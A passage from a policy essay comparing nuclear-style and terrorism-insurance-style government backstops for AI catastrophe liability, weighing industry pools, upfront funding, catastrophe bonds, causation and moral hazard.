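| First payer | Private insurance, about $500 million | Each insurer, up to its deductible | Private insurance, about $500 million |
| Next payer | All plant operators together, about $13 billion | Government 80%, insurer 20% | AI industry pool, low tens of billions |
| After that | Government | No separate layer | Government |

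CSIS mostly prefers the nuclear model, because the industry pays a large sum before taxpayers do. But it is inconsistent, since in its list of main judgements it calls for a backstop in the style of the terrorism law. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insurers less careful.

Neither paper resolves a weakness in the industry layer. Nuclear operators pay most of their share after an accident. Suppose an AI catastrophe costs $30 billion and five developers have promised to contribute equally to a $20 billion pool. After the first $500 million of private insurance, each developer would owe $4 billion and the government would pay the remaining $9.5 billion. But Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe could drive investors away from AI companies, so some developers might not be able to pay.

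Collecting the money in advance would avoid this problem, but $20 billion would then sit idle. Catastrophe bonds are another option, because investors pay before anything goes wrong, but they are expensive and make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

It would also be difficult to decide when the government should pay. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that have no regulator in common, and some of those businesses would have had losses that year anyway. Reddy points out in a newsletter on AI liability that a reactor failure causes harm through a clear chain of events, whereas a model might contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. Developers would probably have to keep records that let investigators trace those steps, and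 the law might have to presume that the model was a cause unless the developer showed otherwise.

CSIS draws a similar lesson from Merck's long dispute with its insurers. It wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total losses must be and which official decides. It also wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but phase it in, because nobody yet has the data to set the amounts.

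CSIS adds that a backstop would cost nothing if the catastrophe never came. There would be no payouts in that case, but a free guarantee would still create moral hazard among insurers from the day it took effect.

Trout and colleagues reply that taxpayers already bear much of this risk, since everyone knows the government could hardly refuse to help after a disaster. If the government commits to helping beforehand, it can charge developers for the guarantee and require better security in return. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private company could produce.
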